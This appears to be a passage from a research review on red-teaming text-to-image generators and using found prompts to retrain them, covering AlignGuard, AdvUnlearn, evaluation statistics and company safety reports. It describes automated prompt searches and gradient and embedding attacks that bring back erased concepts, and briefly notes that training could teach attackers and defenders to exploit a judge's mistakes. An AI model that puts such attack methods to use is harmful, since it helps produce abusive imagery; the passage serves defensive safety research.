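After retraining, the failure rate fell by almost three-quarters on the saved prompts but by only a fifth in the fresh search. Both results can be correct if, for example, most of the saved prompts describe rainy streets and retraining mainly stopped the model from adding umbrellas to those scenes. The new search could then still find failures in prompts about golf courses and garden parties. The result on the saved prompts shows that the known failures are mostly gone, while the fresh search shows how easily the same system can find others.

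The old version scores 75% when rerun on the prompts that had succeeded against it, because new seeds produce new pictures and some prompts had worked only by luck. A developer who skipped this rerun would compare the new version's 20% with 100% and overstate the improvement. Even an unchanged model would seem to improve from 100% to 75%.

Running the same saved prompts on both versions makes the comparison more precise. Suppose 35 prompts produce unsafe images on both versions, 115 only on the old one, 5 only on the new one and 45 on neither. McNemar's test, which OpenAI used for Images 2.5, is based only on the 120 prompts on which the versions differ. If the versions were equally safe, about 60 of these would fail only on the old version, so 115 is very strong evidence of improvement. The five new failures are also worth examining, because retraining may have caused them.

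The fresh searches use different prompts, so this test doesn't apply to them. The four-point gap would be about 2.3 standard errors if all the prompts were independent, but prompts within a run are not, which makes the gap less certain, so the developer should repeat both searches several times. A low score can also reflect a weak prompt-writing model. FLIRT's success rate against the same safeguard doubled after a change of language model.

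The developer could use some of the 160 new failures for retraining and hold back the rest for testing. They should split the failures by run or by scene. If a prompt about a wet golf course is in the training set and a near copy is in the test set, the repair will look better than it is. After retraining, the developer needs to run a new search, because even the held-back prompts come from the old one.

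Saved prompts also become less informative as a model improves. OpenAI's 3,112 test prompts produced so few violations in thinking mode that the company ran them again, for a total of 6,944 generations, to measure its filters accurately. A new search could add different scenes instead of more pictures of the same ones.

### Repairing a model with harmful prompts

AlignGuard (Liu and colleagues, ICCV 2025), earlier called SafetyDPO, shows how harmful prompts can serve as training data. A language model wrote prompts for 723 harmful concepts, then rewrote them without the concept to make pairs of harmful and safe scenes. A developer could use red-team prompts in much the same way, although AlignGuard's prompts didn't come from a search.

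The training method, direct preference optimization, uses a preferred picture and a rejected one for the same prompt. It trains the generator to reconstruct the preferred picture from noise better than the original model does, and the rejected picture worse. AlignGuard uses the harmless picture as the preferred one for both the harmful prompt and the harmless one. Including the harmless prompt helps preserve ordinary image generation.

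After merging the LoRA corrections for the seven categories, Liu and colleagues tested three models on the I2P prompts, which they had not used for training. The table also gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much generated pictures differ statistically from real photographs, with lower scores being better.

| Model | Unsafe on I2P, before | After | FID, before | After |
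|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36% | 11% | 69.8 | 71.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35% | 12% | 70.5 | 72.0 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 31% | 8% | 68.9 | 75.2 |

The unsafe share fell by about two-thirds or more on every model. Image quality barely changed on the two older models and declined more on XL.

Training against one type of harm also reduced others. On Liu and colleagues' own test prompts, the correction for hate alone lowered the average unsafe rate across all seven categories from 51% to 14%, and the merged correction lowered it to 7%. The researchers suggest that different harms share visual features, such as blood in pictures of both violence and self-harm. A developer may therefore benefit from retraining before finding every kind of failure.

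This method needs harmless partner pictures as well as a list of harmful prompts. When Liu and colleagues used a plain black image as the preferred picture instead, 21% of the outputs were still unsafe and the FID rose to 85.4.

A matching picture without the unwanted content is harder to produce when the prompt is safe. A language model can delete the umbrellas from a prompt that openly asks for them, but a prompt about a rainy commute has no such word to delete. A developer could instead generate several pictures from that prompt and pair one that has umbrellas with one that doesn't. ART already generates five pictures to score each safe prompt, so its records could supply such pairs. *ART* calls its datasets "crucial tools to enhance the robustness of text-to-image models", but its experiments test generators without retraining them.

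Liu and colleagues also tried four earlier attack methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Between 43% and 67% of the pictures from the original model were unsafe, compared with 7% to 12% from the repaired one. It is unclear from the main text whether they reran the attacks on the repaired model or reused prompts found on the original.

Ma and colleagues' experiments help to fill this gap because their two safety-trained targets are AlignGuard versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. New AdvPIE searches still found failures in these models, succeeding with 30.5% and 32.5% of prompts, as scored by Gemma.

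### Searching during the repair

*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, a method for removing a single concept, such as nudity, from a model. At each training step, the method uses gradients to search for a change to the prompt that brings the concept back, then adjusts the model so that the altered prompt no longer works. The next search runs on the adjusted model, so it targets the weaknesses that remain.

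Training a model only to forget can damage its other pictures. AdvUnlearn therefore minimizes

removal error on the altered prompt + *γ* × change in the noise estimates for harmless prompts

The second term compares the model with its original version on 243 prompts about ordinary objects. The weight *γ* was 0.3 for nudity. Zhang and colleagues then ran a different gradient attack on each repaired version of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

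| Version | Success of the new attack | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 16.7 |
| Ordinary concept removal | 73.2% | 18.2 |
| With adversarial prompts | 43.5% | 26.5 |
| With adversarial and harmless prompts | 64.8% | 19.9 |
| The same, but retraining the text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |

Adding adversarial prompts to the training made the model much harder to attack but badly damaged its pictures. Also adding harmless prompts restored most of the quality but lost much of the protection. Zhang and colleagues got a better balance by retraining the text encoder instead of the network that removes noise, though a standard measure of how well pictures match their prompts still fell from 0.311 to 0.290. These FIDs, which measure picture quality, aren't comparable with AlignGuard's because the two teams used different numbers of pictures.

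A stronger attack, which adjusts the numbers that represent words instead of choosing real words, still succeeded 39.4% of the time. It requires access to the model's internals, so it matters more for open models than for hosted services. The repair, a new text encoder, also transferred unevenly. It cut attack success from 96% to 16% on the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90% to 61% on DreamShaper, a customized model.

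Searching at every training step is slow. Zhang and colleagues used 30 search steps per training step, so each training step took 79 seconds and the full 1,000 took about 22 hours. With a single search step, training took about three and a half hours and the attack success rate was 28.9%. A picture-based loop such as ART's would probably be much slower, because it generates and examines a finished picture in every round.

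Later work has not removed the tradeoff. *SPEED* (2025) describes the computing demands of AdvUnlearn and a similar method as "extremely high". Its less demanding method lowered the success rate of a white-box attack from 75% to 45% when it included adversarial training. In their work on AutoPrompt, Liu and colleagues again found prompts that worked against AdvUnlearn. *AEGIS* (2026) still calls robust removal that doesn't damage other pictures "a central, unsolved problem".

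*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) reports both the success rate of a new attack and the average time it takes. The time is useful to developers because a repair that makes each attack much slower has some value even if determined attackers eventually succeed.

Work on language models supports searching for attacks repeatedly. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), training against an adaptive attacker improved robustness by 17% more than training against a fixed one. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains its attacker together with varied defending models so that both sides improve. Judges are less reliable for images than for many text tasks, so an image version of this training could also teach the attacker and defender to exploit the judge's mistakes.

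### Data for better filters

Filters are easier to replace than generators, but there is less evidence that red-team data improve filters. OpenAI's image cards report that the company retrained its safety classifier using collected feedback, but they don't separate the effect of adversarial prompts from that of other changes.

The pictures are probably more useful for training a new filter than the safe prompts, which resemble ordinary requests. But people need to label the pictures first, because a filter trained on ART's automatic labels would repeat the errors of the judges that produced them.

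### What companies report

Black Forest Labs gives the clearest account of testing during development. It hired an outside company, Cinder, to test whether early, intermediate and final versions of its FLUX.2 models would produce child sexual abuse material or intimate pictures of real people without their consent. The tests used about 3,800 prompts, some with input pictures, and human labelers judged the results. Black Forest Labs reports that fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions, and that it used the results when deciding to release five models.

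Those percentages are relative. A 98% reduction leaves one failure per 100 prompts if the earlier version failed half the time, but one per 1,000 if it failed 5% of the time. Black Forest Labs also reports that FLUX.2 has less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open models. It had used Cinder's evaluations to refine its own models, while its competitors presumably had not. The comparison would favor FLUX.2 if the final test repeated earlier prompts, and the post doesn't mention a separate set of unseen ones.

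The company acknowledges that its evaluation couldn't directly measure what happens when someone modifies the model after release. This is a serious gap for open models, since further training can undo safeguards.

The company's post doesn't describe an automated search for prompts. For Images 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI automated the evaluation and used prompts designed to break its rules, but its cards for those models don't describe a loop that rewrites prompts based on the resulting images. The Images 2.5 card states that its findings apply to a fixed test set and to the particular models and safeguards tested. Amazon's adaptation of FLIRT for Nova 2 Omni is closer to the systems in the research papers.

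### Releasing prompts and data

Red-team data can help attackers as well as developers. ART's developers released their datasets and trained models, so other researchers could run the original system, whereas Kharlapenko and colleagues had to reconstruct FGPI. But anyone can also use the released models to look for harmful pictures. A company can also train on the public prompts and score well on them without fixing related failures.

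Ma and colleagues acknowledge that AdvPIE could make attacks easier. They write that they do not release the prompts or examples of harmful images and have redacted sensitive outputs, but the paper links to the source code and its appendix prints complete sequences of prompts. Withholding prompts offers limited protection when the code is public, because users can generate new ones with AdvPIE, which needs no training.

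Secrecy also makes research harder to check. Readers can see that some of AdvPIE's supposedly harmless prompts openly describe gore, but only because the paper prints them. One compromise would be to publish the judges' labels and the results for every prompt, but share the prompts and pictures only with approved researchers. Others could then recalculate success rates and error bars without receiving a list of attacks.

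Telling the developer about successful prompts before publication helps most with hosted services, where the company can change the filters for everyone. It helps less with open models because, as Black Forest Labs notes, a company can't withdraw every copy after release. Prompts that work on a downloaded version may keep working long after the developer has fixed the next one.
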